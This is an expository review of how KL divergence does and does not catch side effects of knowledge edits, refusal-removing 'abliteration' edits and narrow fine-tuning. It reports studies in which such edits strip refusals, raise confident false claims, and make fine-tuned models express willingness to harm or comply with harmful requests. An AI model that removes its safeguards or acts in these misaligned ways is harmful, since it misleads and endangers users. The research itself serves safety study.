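KLOD computes its penalties only on the edit prompts, yet its KL on unrelated prompts was about a ninth of LocFT-BF's. KLOD still changed more than half of the unrelated predictions, while general ability fell by just over one point. Running only the ability benchmarks would have missed nearly all of this damage, but measuring KL at the answer tokens would have revealed it. KL was less useful for comparing AlphaEdit with UltraEdit, because UltraEdit had a slightly lower KL and kept its general ability but changed more of the unrelated predictions.

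The choice of token positions can also reverse a ranking. When Jeong and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, UltraEdit had a lower KL than KLOD at the prompt tokens (0.19 against 0.26 nats) but a higher one at the answer tokens (2.99 against 1.54). UltraEdit also left fewer predictions unchanged (12.9 percent against 29.5), so an evaluator who averaged KL over the prompt would have chosen the worse method.

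### Whether the edited answer leaks

Jeong and colleagues also checked which answers replaced the original predictions. After the 3,000 CounterFact edits with KLOD, 55.3 percent of Llama's unrelated predictions had changed. Of all unrelated predictions, 12.0 percent had switched to the new answer from the edit and 43.2 percent to something else. On ZsRE, 13.5 percent had changed, but only 0.05 percent to the edited answer. The damage thus differed greatly between the two benchmarks, in kind as well as amount.

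Without the KL penalties, 19.0 percent of predictions on CounterFact switched to the edited answer (leaks) and 79.0 percent switched to something else. As well as lowering divergence, the penalties cut leaks by 37 percent and other changes by 45 percent. Leaks therefore made up a slightly larger share of the changes that remained.

These counts lack a control. CounterFact's unrelated prompts take the same kind of answer as the edit, so a prediction that moved away from "French" at random might land on "English" anyway. To show that the edit caused the switch, we would need to know how often predictions moved to a comparable answer that no edit had used. On the other hand, the counts include only switches to the answer from the edit paired with each prompt, so an answer that leaked from any of the other 2,999 edits is usually counted among the other changes.

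*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether edits leak more often onto unrelated prompts that share words with them. The researchers made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit. For an edit to "Justin Fleming was originally from", a similar prompt might be "Andrew Durante is originally from". They also had a language model reword the unrelated prompts to ask for the same facts with as few of the edit's words as possible.

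They measure leakage as the share of unrelated prompts on which an edited answer for the same relation appears among the edited model's top 20, 50 or 100 tokens. They also report total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL of the two models' distributions from their midpoint, but not plain KL. The table gives the versions of these two scores computed on the top 50 tokens of either model.

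| Measure | Prompts sharing words | Reworded prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.293 | 0.245 | 1.20 |
| Total variation | 0.565 | 0.499 | 1.13 |
| Top token changed | 56.6% | 49.3% | 1.15 |
| Edited answer in top 20 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 1.10 |
| Edited answer in top 50 | 8.5% | 4.3% | 1.98 |
| Edited answer in top 100 | 14.2% | 7.2% | 1.97 |

On prompts that shared words with the edit, divergence scores were only 13 to 20 percent higher, but edited answers were about twice as likely to be in the top 50 or 100. Total variation was close to the flip rate in both groups, as it was for compressed models. Someone who saw only those two figures could mistake the damage for random noise.

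The leak was mostly too weak to affect what the model would write. The two groups hardly differed in the top 20, so the difference lies further down, where a token usually has a tiny probability. Rizwan and colleagues also count answers among the edited model's top tokens without subtracting those that were already there before the edit. Their experiment is good evidence that shared words raise the ranking of edited answers, but it doesn't show that users would often see them. It also doesn't show that a low divergence score can hide a leak, since a model that has changed half of its top tokens would exceed any reasonable limit on divergence.

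A milder edit could still pass such a limit. Suppose an edit raises the probability of its new answer from 0.1 to 1.1 percent on every unrelated prompt and leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged. The KL is 0.0077 nats, below the level at which accuracy began to fall in the earlier noise experiment. If the model samples its answers to 1,000 such prompts, the edited answer will appear about 11 times instead of once. If the edit had instead spread the same increase, from 0.1 to 1.1 percent in total, across a hundred miscellaneous tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, the KL would be identical, but no single wrong answer would keep recurring.

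### How the choice of prompts changes the result

All these measures depend on which prompts the evaluator includes. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson et al., 2023) showed this early on, and already used KL divergence to measure locality. Its test puts the edited statement in front of each unrelated CounterFact prompt, for example "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". In GPT-J (6 billion parameters), adding the statement lowered the share of prompts on which the correct answer was more probable than the edited one from 82 to 40 percent after a MEMIT edit, and from 79 to 33 percent after a ROME edit. The edits explain only part of this, since the share also fell from 83 to 63 percent in the unedited model.

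When the prompts included the edited statement, KL divergence rose about elevenfold for MEMIT and fivefold for ROME, but only 60 percent for a simple fine-tuning method, so MEMIT had the lowest KL on the ordinary prompts and fine-tuning had the lowest on the prompts with the edited statement. Only the ratios between the KL values are usable, because the published values appear to be too small. The published KL for ROME on the prompts with the edited statement is 0.000018, but by Pinsker's inequality, the changes in probability that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report imply an average KL of at least 0.026 nats per prompt. The software may have averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing.

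*Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents EVK-Bench, a benchmark that uses noisy versions of the edit prompts instead of written test prompts. It adds random noise to the vectors that represent the words of the subject, the relation or the whole prompt, which gives 6,000 inputs near the edits that correspond to no actual text. The score is the cosine similarity between the model's final internal vectors before and after the edit, multiplied by 100, so an unchanged model scores 100.

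In tests on Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit did clearly better than MEMIT on CounterFact's unrelated prompts (77.2 against 70.1 percent), but the two were nearly equal on the noisy inputs (83.3 and 83.7 percent). A researcher could therefore report a large advantage for AlphaEdit on Llama or none, depending on the prompts used. With GPT-J, AlphaEdit scored higher on both.

EVK-Bench covers inputs that nobody would think to write, but its scores are hard to interpret. The model may still treat a slightly altered "Space Needle" as the Space Needle. If so, the answer should change to "Paris", and the benchmark counts a successful edit as damage. Cosine similarity also doesn't show which answers became more likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks overestimate editing methods, partly because these methods succeed on over 90 percent of edits but score lower on EVK-Bench. That comparison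 proves little, since a success rate and a cosine similarity are different quantities.

Edits are more likely to damage other facts about the edited subject than facts about other subjects. If an edit changes a player's team, the player's nationality should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such facts on GPT-J and found that five editing methods turned an average of 65 percent of them from right to wrong. AlphaEdit was the worst of the five, at 71 percent, although it had the best CounterFact locality of the existing methods that Liu, Chen and colleagues tested on the same model. The two studies used different edits, so their results are not directly comparable, but they show that a good result on one kind of prompt guarantees little about another.

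If an edit changes a player's team, other facts about the player that depend on the team should change too. Measuring KL divergence on prompts about those facts would count the necessary updates as damage, so evaluators have to decide beforehand which answers should change with the edit.

### Testing for the leaked answer

KL divergence is better than an answer key for measuring how much an edit disturbs unrelated prompts. To find out whether the disturbance favours the edited answer, an evaluator can also measure that answer's probability on each unrelated prompt before and after the edit. A few comparable answers that no edit used can serve as controls. For example, if an edit changes a landmark's location to Paris, and "Paris" then gains probability on questions about other landmarks while "Madrid" and "Berlin" don't, the edit has spilled over onto those questions.

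CounterFact already contains a rough version of this test, because its usual score compares the original answer with the edited one. However, that score registers a leak only when the edited answer becomes more likely than the original. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also report the difference between the two probabilities, which captures smaller shifts. After ROME edits to GPT-J, on the prompts that began with the edited statement, the probability of the correct answer went from an average of 11 percentage points above that of the edited answer to 12 points below it. This difference shows that the change favoured the edited answer, which cannot be inferred from the fivefold rise in KL alone.

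A leak test can't replace KL divergence, because it detects a changed prediction only when the new prediction is the edited answer. In KLOD's results, the new prediction was something else in 78 percent of the changes on CounterFact and more than 99 percent on ZsRE.

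## An edit that removes refusal and also shifts truthfulness

Some weight edits suppress a model's refusals, and the people who make them often check for side effects by requiring a low KL divergence on harmless prompts. The possible side effects are less obvious than after a fact edit, but the edited models have repeatedly done worse on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, such as "Can juice fasts detoxify the body?", that each have a popular but false answer.

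### Lower scores on TruthfulQA

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that editing models to remove refusal also lowered their TruthfulQA scores. Their main table covers the largest model from each of five families. For these models, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics stayed within 1.5 points of the original, but TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. In the full results, all 13 models scored lower on TruthfulQA, by up to 5.9 points.

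All 13 edits had a KL below 0.1 nats on harmless prompts, and within that range the published KL values poorly predicted how far TruthfulQA scores fell (rank correlation of about 0.2). The edit to Llama-2 13B had the highest KL (0.092 nats) and one of the smallest drops (1.4 points), while the edit to Yi 6B had half that KL and the largest drop. This evidence is weak because KL values from different models are hard to compare and there are only 13 edits.

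A hobbyist's post, *what does abliteration actually cost*, compared one popular model, Qwen3.5-27B, with a downloaded copy that had been edited. ("Abliteration" is a common name for this kind of edit.) The edited copy's MMLU score was only 0.66 points lower, at 83.78 percent instead of 84.44. Its MC2 score on TruthfulQA, which is the share of probability given to true answers among all the listed ones, was 6.87 points lower, at 51.39 percent instead of 58.25. Anyone who had run only MMLU would have concluded that the edit did almost no damage.

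The publisher of that copy had not screened it for KL, and the author guessed that this caused about three quarters of the loss. The author then made a new edit of the same model with screening, and its KL on harmless prompts was 0.034 nats. When the author tested all the copies together, the unscreened one had lost 7.02 points and the screened one 6.16, so screening recovered only 0.86 points, about an eighth of the loss. On a stricter score that counts fully correct choices, the original model got 329 of the 817 questions right, the unscreened copy 282 and the screened copy 288. The six-question difference between the two copies could easily be chance. The screened edit also suppressed refusals more completely, so the comparison may understate what screening achieves. Even so, a low KL did not prevent the loss.

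### Choosing between a true and a false answer

The same author's third post, *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* (2026), examines what kind of change produced the lower score. It could be an artefact of the benchmark, because TruthfulQA's multiple-choice options contain clues. One question asks what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake. Several of the options involve falling in or drowning, so "Nothing happens" stands out. According to the post, using clues like this to choose answers without seeing the question gives about two-thirds accuracy. The author therefore switched to 790 questions from a newer version of the benchmark, which pairs the best true answer to each question with the best false one.

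For each question, the author computed a truth margin. If $T$ is the true answer, $F$ the false one, and $n_T$ and $n_F$ their lengths in tokens, the margin is

$$m=\frac{1}{n_T}\ln P(T\mid\text{question})-\frac{1}{n_F}\ln P(F\mid\text{question})$$

The model gets the question right if $m$ is above zero. The author made one screened edit to each of four models.

| Model | Questions right before | Questions right after | p-value | Average change in truth margin |
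|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.9% | 46.3% | 0.0005 | −0.113 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 42.4% | 0.065 | −0.082 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 45.6% | 44.6% | 0.20 | −0.016 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.3% | 51.7% | 0.33 | −0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the edit favoured neither kind of answer. These figures come from prompts that begin with six sample questions and answers. The author also tried removing the samples and using total log-probabilities instead of averages per token, separately and together, which gives three more versions of the test. Qwen's score fell significantly in all four versions, and Llama's fell significantly in the three additional ones. Yi's and Gemma's scores did not fall significantly in any version. Llama's margins shifted clearly in the first version without a significant fall in its score. This can happen because a shift in the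 margin changes an answer only when the two options were already close.

Fluency could also explain the result. False answers are often familiar phrases, such as the claim that swallowed gum "takes seven years to digest", while the true answers tend to be flatter. An edit that merely made the model prefer smooth text would then lower its score. To check this, the author fitted a regression for each model, where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the truth margin on question $i$:

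$$\Delta_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{fluency}_i+\beta_2\,\text{word frequency}_i+\beta_3\,\text{length}_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Each of the three features is the false answer's value minus the true answer's, with fluency rated by GPT-2, an older model. The intercept $\beta_0$ estimates how far the margin would move if the two answers matched on all three features. It was −0.120 for Qwen and −0.083 for Llama, almost the same as the raw changes. Together, the features explained at most 3 percent of the variation between questions. Gemma's intercept was −0.013, which was barely significant, and Yi's was not significant.

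The regression rules out these three features but not other differences in wording. The true answer about juice fasts is that "There is no scientific evidence" for the idea, and the false one begins with "Yes". If the edit made the model more inclined to agree, it would lower the margin on every question of this kind, even if it had no effect on truthfulness itself. The author tested this explanation, but the result was inconclusive. Questions whose true answer is affirmative would help distinguish a tendency to agree from a change in truthfulness.

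### Whether the model still represents the truth

A model might give more false answers because the edit erased knowledge, or because it changed which answers the model favours without erasing any. The evaluator tried to distinguish these causes with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. As the model processes a statement such as "Lisbon is in Portugal", the evaluator records its activations as a vector $h$. The probe computes $w\cdot h+b$ and labels the statement true if the result is positive. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ using statements whose truth is known, and the evaluator then measures the probe's accuracy on statements left out of training.

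If the edit had erased knowledge, the probe's accuracy should have fallen along with the model's score. In Qwen, it went from 0.873 to 0.867, a change well within chance variation. It also held steady in the other three models. The author concludes that the edited Qwen and Llama can still distinguish true from false statements internally but have become more likely to state the popular falsehood.

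The conclusion is plausible, but the probe is weaker evidence for it than the figures suggest. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, points out that a probe can reach high accuracy from the wording of its input alone. Kazei therefore compared probes of the activations with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, subject area and expected difficulty. For predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, the activations added at most about 3 percentage points. For Llama 3.2 3B, they added 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions, so in some models the activations do carry information beyond those features.

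The truth probe needs the same kind of control, especially if true answers in TruthfulQA tend to deny something. A classifier could then do well by detecting words like "no". If much of the 0.873 came from such clues, it would stay the same after almost any edit, even one that damaged the model's knowledge. Kazei also notes that a probe may read a property that the model doesn't use. The small drop on MMLU is separate evidence that the edit left most knowledge intact, although the author measured it only on the unscreened copy.

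### False claims in free answers

People rarely ask a model to choose between two prepared answers, so the models were also tested on answers they wrote themselves. The predictions, grading procedure and analysis were registered before any answers were generated. The original and edited versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma then answered all 790 questions using greedy decoding. A language model checked each answer for false claims against TruthfulQA's reference answers, without knowing which version had written the answer. An answer counted as false only if a second, stronger model agreed.

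| Model | Answers with a false claim before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.6% | 30.6% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.2% | 47.7% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.5% | 30.8% | not significant |

Qwen's 12-point rise is more than three times its drop in the forced-choice test. The author had registered Gemma as a control because it showed no clear loss in that test. If Gemma had also made more false claims in its answers, the forced-choice result would have been a poor guide to which models an edit affects.

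Much of Qwen's increase came from invented details in otherwise correct answers. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original model said it has no recorded composer, but the edited model confidently named someone. A forced-choice test with two fixed answers can't detect this kind of error, which may be why that test showed a smaller effect.

A general loss of certainty does not seem to explain the edited models' additional errors. Greedy decoding rules out errors from random sampling, and the spread of the edited models' next-token distributions was within a few percent of the originals'. In the forced-choice test, the margins moved towards the false answer by a roughly constant amount, whereas a general loss of certainty would have shrunk them towards zero.

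### McNemar's test

The p-values above come from McNemar's test, which checks whether a yes-or-no outcome changes more often in one direction than the other. The test requires both models' results on each question, and the next table gives these for Qwen's free answers. The post reports the counts of 115 and 20, and the other two counts follow from the percentages.

| | Edited model truthful | Edited model false |
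|---|---|---|
| Reference model truthful | 528 | 115 |
| Reference model false | 20 | 127 |

The 655 questions in the 528 and 127 cells can't show a direction, since the outcome didn't change. The test uses only the other 135, which are flips between truthful and false. If the edit favoured neither direction, each flip would be like the toss of a fair coin, and about half of them would be towards falsehood. The probability of a split as uneven as 115 to 20, in either direction, is

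$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{20}\binom{135}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{135}\approx 2\times10^{-17}$$

In the earlier formula, the volume is 135 changed answers. Only 15 percent of the changes were improvements, compared with 46 to 50 percent in the two compressed copies that Kübler and colleagues tested. For Llama, the published figures imply roughly 110 changed answers, of which about 30 percent were improvements. The edits changed similar numbers of answers in the two models, so most of the difference in harm came from the direction of the changes.

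McNemar's test can detect much smaller effects than a comparison of two percentages. In the forced-choice test, Qwen lost a net 28 of the 790 questions, a drop of 3.5 points. Both versions answered the same questions, and the p-value implies that only about 60 outcomes changed, so the standard error of the difference is about 1 point and the drop is clearly significant. If the two scores had come from separate groups of 790 questions, the standard error would be 2.5 points, and the drop could easily be chance. As Kübler and colleagues show, questions on which both models get the same result add computation but no information about whether the edited model is worse. They recommend removing questions unlikely to flip, and with one such method they cut a large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the flips.

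The test accounts for only one source of chance, the choice of questions. It shows that this edited copy of Qwen makes more false claims on questions like these. Each model was edited only once, so the tiny p-value doesn't measure how much the result would vary if Qwen were edited again slightly differently.

### Why refusal and truthfulness might be connected

A model may decline a request because it is harmful, or decline a question because nobody knows the answer, such as who wrote a particular tune. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, examined whether these two kinds of refusal share a basis inside the model. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts: a question that nobody could answer, for example about a fictional person; a request that the model should refuse for safety; and an acceptable version of each. For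 each kind of refusal, they computed the average difference in activations between the refused prompts and the acceptable ones.

The two differences pointed in similar directions. At the layer where they matched best, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised refusals for lack of knowledge, with an accuracy of 80 to 86 percent. A classifier trained on refusals for lack of knowledge recognised safety refusals with an accuracy of only 58 to 63 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance.

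An edit aimed at safety refusals could therefore also make a model less likely to admit it doesn't know something, which would explain the invented composer. Kazei found something similar in Qwen3-1.7B. Pushing the model's activations away from refusal while it answered turned most of its "I don't know" replies into confident wrong answers but left its correct answers intact.

These experiments make the explanation credible but don't confirm it. Son and colleagues did not measure truthfulness after an edit, and Kazei temporarily changed a small model's activations, not its weights. The explanation also doesn't account for Gemma-2-9B, which was one of the six models with similar directions but did not make more false claims. The write-up of the TruthfulQA experiments suggests measuring how far the refusal and truth directions overlap in each model, which its author knew of nobody having done.

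### Whether KL would have stayed small on the truth questions

The third post makes two claims about KL, one better supported than the other. The first is that the screening score did not detect the change because the harmless prompts did not include the TruthfulQA questions. That is correct, and this omission is the gap in the test panel described earlier.

The author also claims that KL would have stayed small even on the TruthfulQA questions, but describes this as reasoning, not measurement. The model gets 49.9 percent of these questions right, which the author takes to mean that it is nearly undecided on them. A small shift can then reverse an answer while adding little to the KL, as in the earlier yes/no example.

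The true answer came out ahead on 49.9 percent of questions, but this doesn't show that the questions were close calls. A model that was certain of every answer and right half of the time would get the same result. Showing that the questions were close requires the distribution of the margins. Qwen's average margin moved by 0.113 nats per token, yet only about 60 of 790 answers changed, which suggests that most questions were not very close.

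The result would also depend on how the evaluator computed KL. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, each ten tokens long and equally likely. A shift of 0.113 nats per token lowers the odds of the true answer by a factor of about three, so its probability falls from 50 to 24 percent. The KL divergence over the whole answer is 0.15 nats, which exceeds the usual limit of 0.1, but the average per token is only 0.015. The screen measures divergence only at the first token, where it could be anywhere from zero to 0.15.

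The free answers don't show how large the divergence was either. If the rise from 18.6 to 30.6 percent also occurred when the models sampled their answers, the average KL over whole replies would be at least 0.037 nats. For 100-token replies, that minimum is less than 0.0004 nats per token. The true value could be far higher, because the edit may also have changed the wording of many answers.

The post's data are consistent with either high or low KL on the 790 prompts. The author could settle this by running both models on those prompts and computing KL. If KL is high, adding such questions to the panel would have been enough to catch the problem. If it is low, no limit on KL would have caught it, and an evaluator would have to count false claims directly.

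### How much weight the result can bear

The case is strongest for Qwen, where two measurements agree and the effect in free answers is large. Two of the four models showed no significant forced-choice effect, and the author did not test Yi's free answers. Because the models differ in family, size and training, we can't tell from this experiment why some lost truthfulness and others didn't. The result for Gemma is also uncertain. According to the post, another group measured a drop of 8.3 points for Gemma on the standard multiple-choice version, but the clues in that format may have contributed to the drop.

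The grading was imperfect. On a sample that a person labelled without seeing the judges' verdicts, the agreement was 0.61 by Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Random mistakes of this kind would not create a difference between the models. If the judges wrongly flag a share $\alpha$ of truthful answers and miss a share $\beta$ of false ones, and do so equally for both models, then

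$$\text{measured difference}=(1-\alpha-\beta)\times\text{true difference}$$

Such errors make the gap look smaller than it is. They could exaggerate it only if the judges graded the edited model's answers more harshly, for example because its style had changed. The two judges also belong to the same model family and may make the same mistakes.

Answer length could also matter. An answer counts as false if any claim in it is false, so a model that writes more claims per answer will give more false answers even if each claim is as reliable as before. Counting the claims in each answer would show how much of the rise comes from the added claims.

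LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under the forum's rule against text that a language model wrote or edited. Readers probably scrutinized the post less than they would have if it had been published, though the rejection has no bearing on the data. The author's two earlier posts link to their code, so others can repeat the multiple-choice tests. The post cites three later papers that found lower TruthfulQA scores after similar edits to other models. Those papers support the multiple-choice drop, but not the larger effect in free answers.

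*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) provides independent evidence from a task with nothing to refuse. Fafuła tested edited versions of two newer models, one Gemma and one Qwen. Each model read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and predicted whether a company's shares would rise or fall over the following week. With 60 Polish companies, 18 weeks and five attempts at each prediction, this gave 5,400 decisions per version, and the original models never refused.

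The edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. Fafuła had preregistered the prediction of greater optimism, and the shift also appeared in weeks when the market fell. When the models had to write a sentence against their own decision, both edited versions used fewer words expressing uncertainty and wrote more, which makes the concern about length more serious. Stated confidence fell slightly for Gemma and clearly rose for Qwen.

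Fafuła measured optimism instead of truthfulness, and both edits came from a single publisher, so this isn't a replication. The study still shows a directional shift in behaviour far from what the edit was meant to change, this time in a Gemma model too. Fafuła has released all the decisions and the analysis code, but not the briefs. Such comparisons can easily go wrong. In an early run, the edited Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, and Fafuła had to discard the run and collect those decisions again.

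Fafuła did not measure KL. By Pinsker's inequality, a shift of 12.2 points requires an average divergence of at least 0.030 nats, and a shift of 7.4 points requires at least 0.011. Both minimums are well below the usual limit of 0.1 nats, so edits with these shifts could pass even if the evaluator computed KL on the share-price questions themselves.

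## Fine-tuning experiments: broad changes from narrow training, and KL as a penalty

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes and found that it also expressed a willingness to harm people. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek-V3.1. Asked to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", a copy trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while a copy trained on insecure code described shooting the person.

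### Why one kind of example can change many answers

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a training step on one prompt also affects others. Let $m(x')$ be the log-probability of a bad answer to some other prompt $x'$ minus that of a good one. A small training step that makes the bad answer $b$ to prompt $x$ more likely changes this margin by about

$$\Delta m(x')\approx\eta\,\nabla m(x')^{\top}\,\nabla\ln P(b\mid x)$$

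where $\eta$ is the step size and the gradients are with respect to the weights. If the two gradients have nothing in common, the other answer stays the same. If bad answers on many subjects depend on the same weights, the product is positive for all of them, and every step pushes them in the same direction.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measures such a shift directly in three fine-tuned copies of a model, one each for medicine, finance and sport. The copies gave misaligned replies to 27 to 35 percent of prompts outside their own subject. Fine-tuning also raised the probability of a fixed misaligned answer relative to an aligned one in all 50 pairs for the medical and finance copies, and in 49 of 50 for the sport copy. The medical copy wrote the answers, which partly explains its own result but not those of the other two. On ten further pairs, each copy shifted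 towards the misaligned answer in nine. In Felicio's compressed models, by contrast, about half of the close margins moved in each direction.

The broad change can also be easier to learn than the narrow one. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained one set of models that gave bad advice only on medical questions and another set that was misaligned in general. The generally misaligned models fitted the medical training data better, with smaller changes to the weights, and random noise in the weights damaged that fit less. Readers of the post suggested that this may be because a selective model has to judge whether each question is medical. If it is only 95 percent sure, hedging adds about 0.05 nats to its training loss, which a model that always gives bad advice avoids.

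### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned each of 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, twice on insecure code. They compared each with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment somewhat. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another language model graded the completions from 0 to 10.

Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned in both runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower than its secure-code copy, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. Three others changed significantly in only one run. The effect was larger in larger models (a correlation of 0.67 when GPT-4o is included), but this trend came mainly from the few models with more than 200 billion parameters.

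The training data mattered at least as much. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became significantly more misaligned. This may be partly because their test sentences are about harm and safety, which is close to what the models learn from the medical data.

Loss of truthfulness was partly separate from misalignment. After training on insecure code, 15 model-and-run combinations got significantly worse on the alignment test, TruthfulQA or both: eight only on TruthfulQA, two only on the alignment test and five on both. Someone who monitored only the alignment test would have missed more than half of the affected combinations.

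Stopping training early often helped. In the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. A real change can be too small to reach significance, so this means only that the test didn't detect a problem at that point. With medical advice, misalignment appeared when the models had learned about 39 percent of the task, and stopping early never avoided it without giving up more than a tenth of what they had learned.

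*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* is less encouraging about changing the training schedule. None of the 29 schedules it reports for one model and subject gave better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Both results can be true, because training loss can keep falling after a model has mostly mastered a task. An early checkpoint may then write insecure code almost as reliably as the final one but still have a higher loss.

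### Harmless training data

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using five ordinary datasets. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7 percent of them. With a small adapter trained on 1,600 everyday instructions and answers, it complied with 34 to 59 percent, depending on the dataset and the random seed.

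The effect on refusal depended heavily on the training data. Alpaca, which also supplies the harmless prompts for the KL screen on refusal edits, weakened refusal in all 21 adapters trained on it for the seven main models. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusal intact. Even with the same model and data, changing only the random seed moved harmful compliance by up to 26 points.

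Cao and colleagues' results also suggest a problem with measuring KL on harmless prompts. They used a probe to measure how harmful each request appeared in the model's activations just before the reply begins, which is also where the refusal screen computes its score. In the models that refused less, the probe's readings for harmful requests had moved closer to harmless, but its readings for harmless requests had not changed. The change most closely tied to refusal was therefore absent on harmless prompts, the kind that the screen uses. Cao and colleagues did not measure KL, which may still have been high on harmless prompts for other reasons, such as a new writing style. If so, a high score would not have shown whether refusal had changed.

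### Adding KL to the training objective

Trainers can also use KL to prevent unwanted changes, by adding it to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss}=\text{task loss}+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in A}\left[\mathrm{KL}_x\right]$$

Here $A$ is a set of prompts, $\mathrm{KL}_x$ is the divergence from the original model on prompt $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, the penalty can also limit changes on prompts outside $A$, just as narrow training can cause bad behaviour on prompts unlike the training data.

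Turner, Soligo and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for using KL as a penalty. Without the penalty, a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad answers to about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. They then penalised KL on similar questions about other subjects, such as finance. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

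Adding good examples from other subjects to the training data worked much worse. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. This misalignment disappeared only with 12 good examples for each bad one, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

Their penalty had two useful features. It covered questions on the subjects to which the bad behaviour would otherwise spread, and it used both good and bad answers to those questions, so it also applied to text the original model would rarely write.

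*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) instead computed the penalty on the harmful training examples. The table shows its results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The general questions are unrelated to the training subject.

| Training data | Misaligned on general questions, no penalty | With KL penalty | Misaligned on the training subject, no penalty | With KL penalty |
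|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut general misalignment by about 91 percent and led to fewer incoherent replies. But the models learned much less of the behaviour in the training data, whereas Turner, Soligo and colleagues' model lost none of it. The choice of prompts for the penalty is a likely cause, though it may not explain the whole difference because the two experiments also used different data and settings. A penalty on the training examples directly opposes the intended change, which the model is free to learn when the penalty applies to other subjects instead.

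The KL penalty also prevented learning on a harmless task. Kaczér and colleagues taught the model arithmetic with the meanings of some symbols swapped, so that "+" meant multiplication, for example. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 30 to 38 percent on the three altered versions. With the KL penalty, it scored 0 to 1 percent, no better than before training. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 45 percent with the penalty and 42 percent without it. The penalty can therefore block learning of tasks that contradict what the model already does, but it doesn't block all new learning.

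Other methods sometimes work better than a KL penalty. In the 2025 experiments, mixing in 5 percent of ordinary safe examples reduced general misalignment by 87 percent, almost as much as the KL penalty did, and preserved performance on the training task, though many replies were incoherent. In a later version of the paper, Kaczér and colleagues report that the best method overall was to choose the added examples by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predict them.

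### Predicting forgetting from KL on the new task

Fine-tuning often makes a model worse at things it could already do, which researchers call forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the KL divergence on the new task, where the model is supposed to change, predicts how much the model forgets. The screens described earlier instead measure KL where nothing should change.

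"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers. Others used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting at the same level of skill on the new task.

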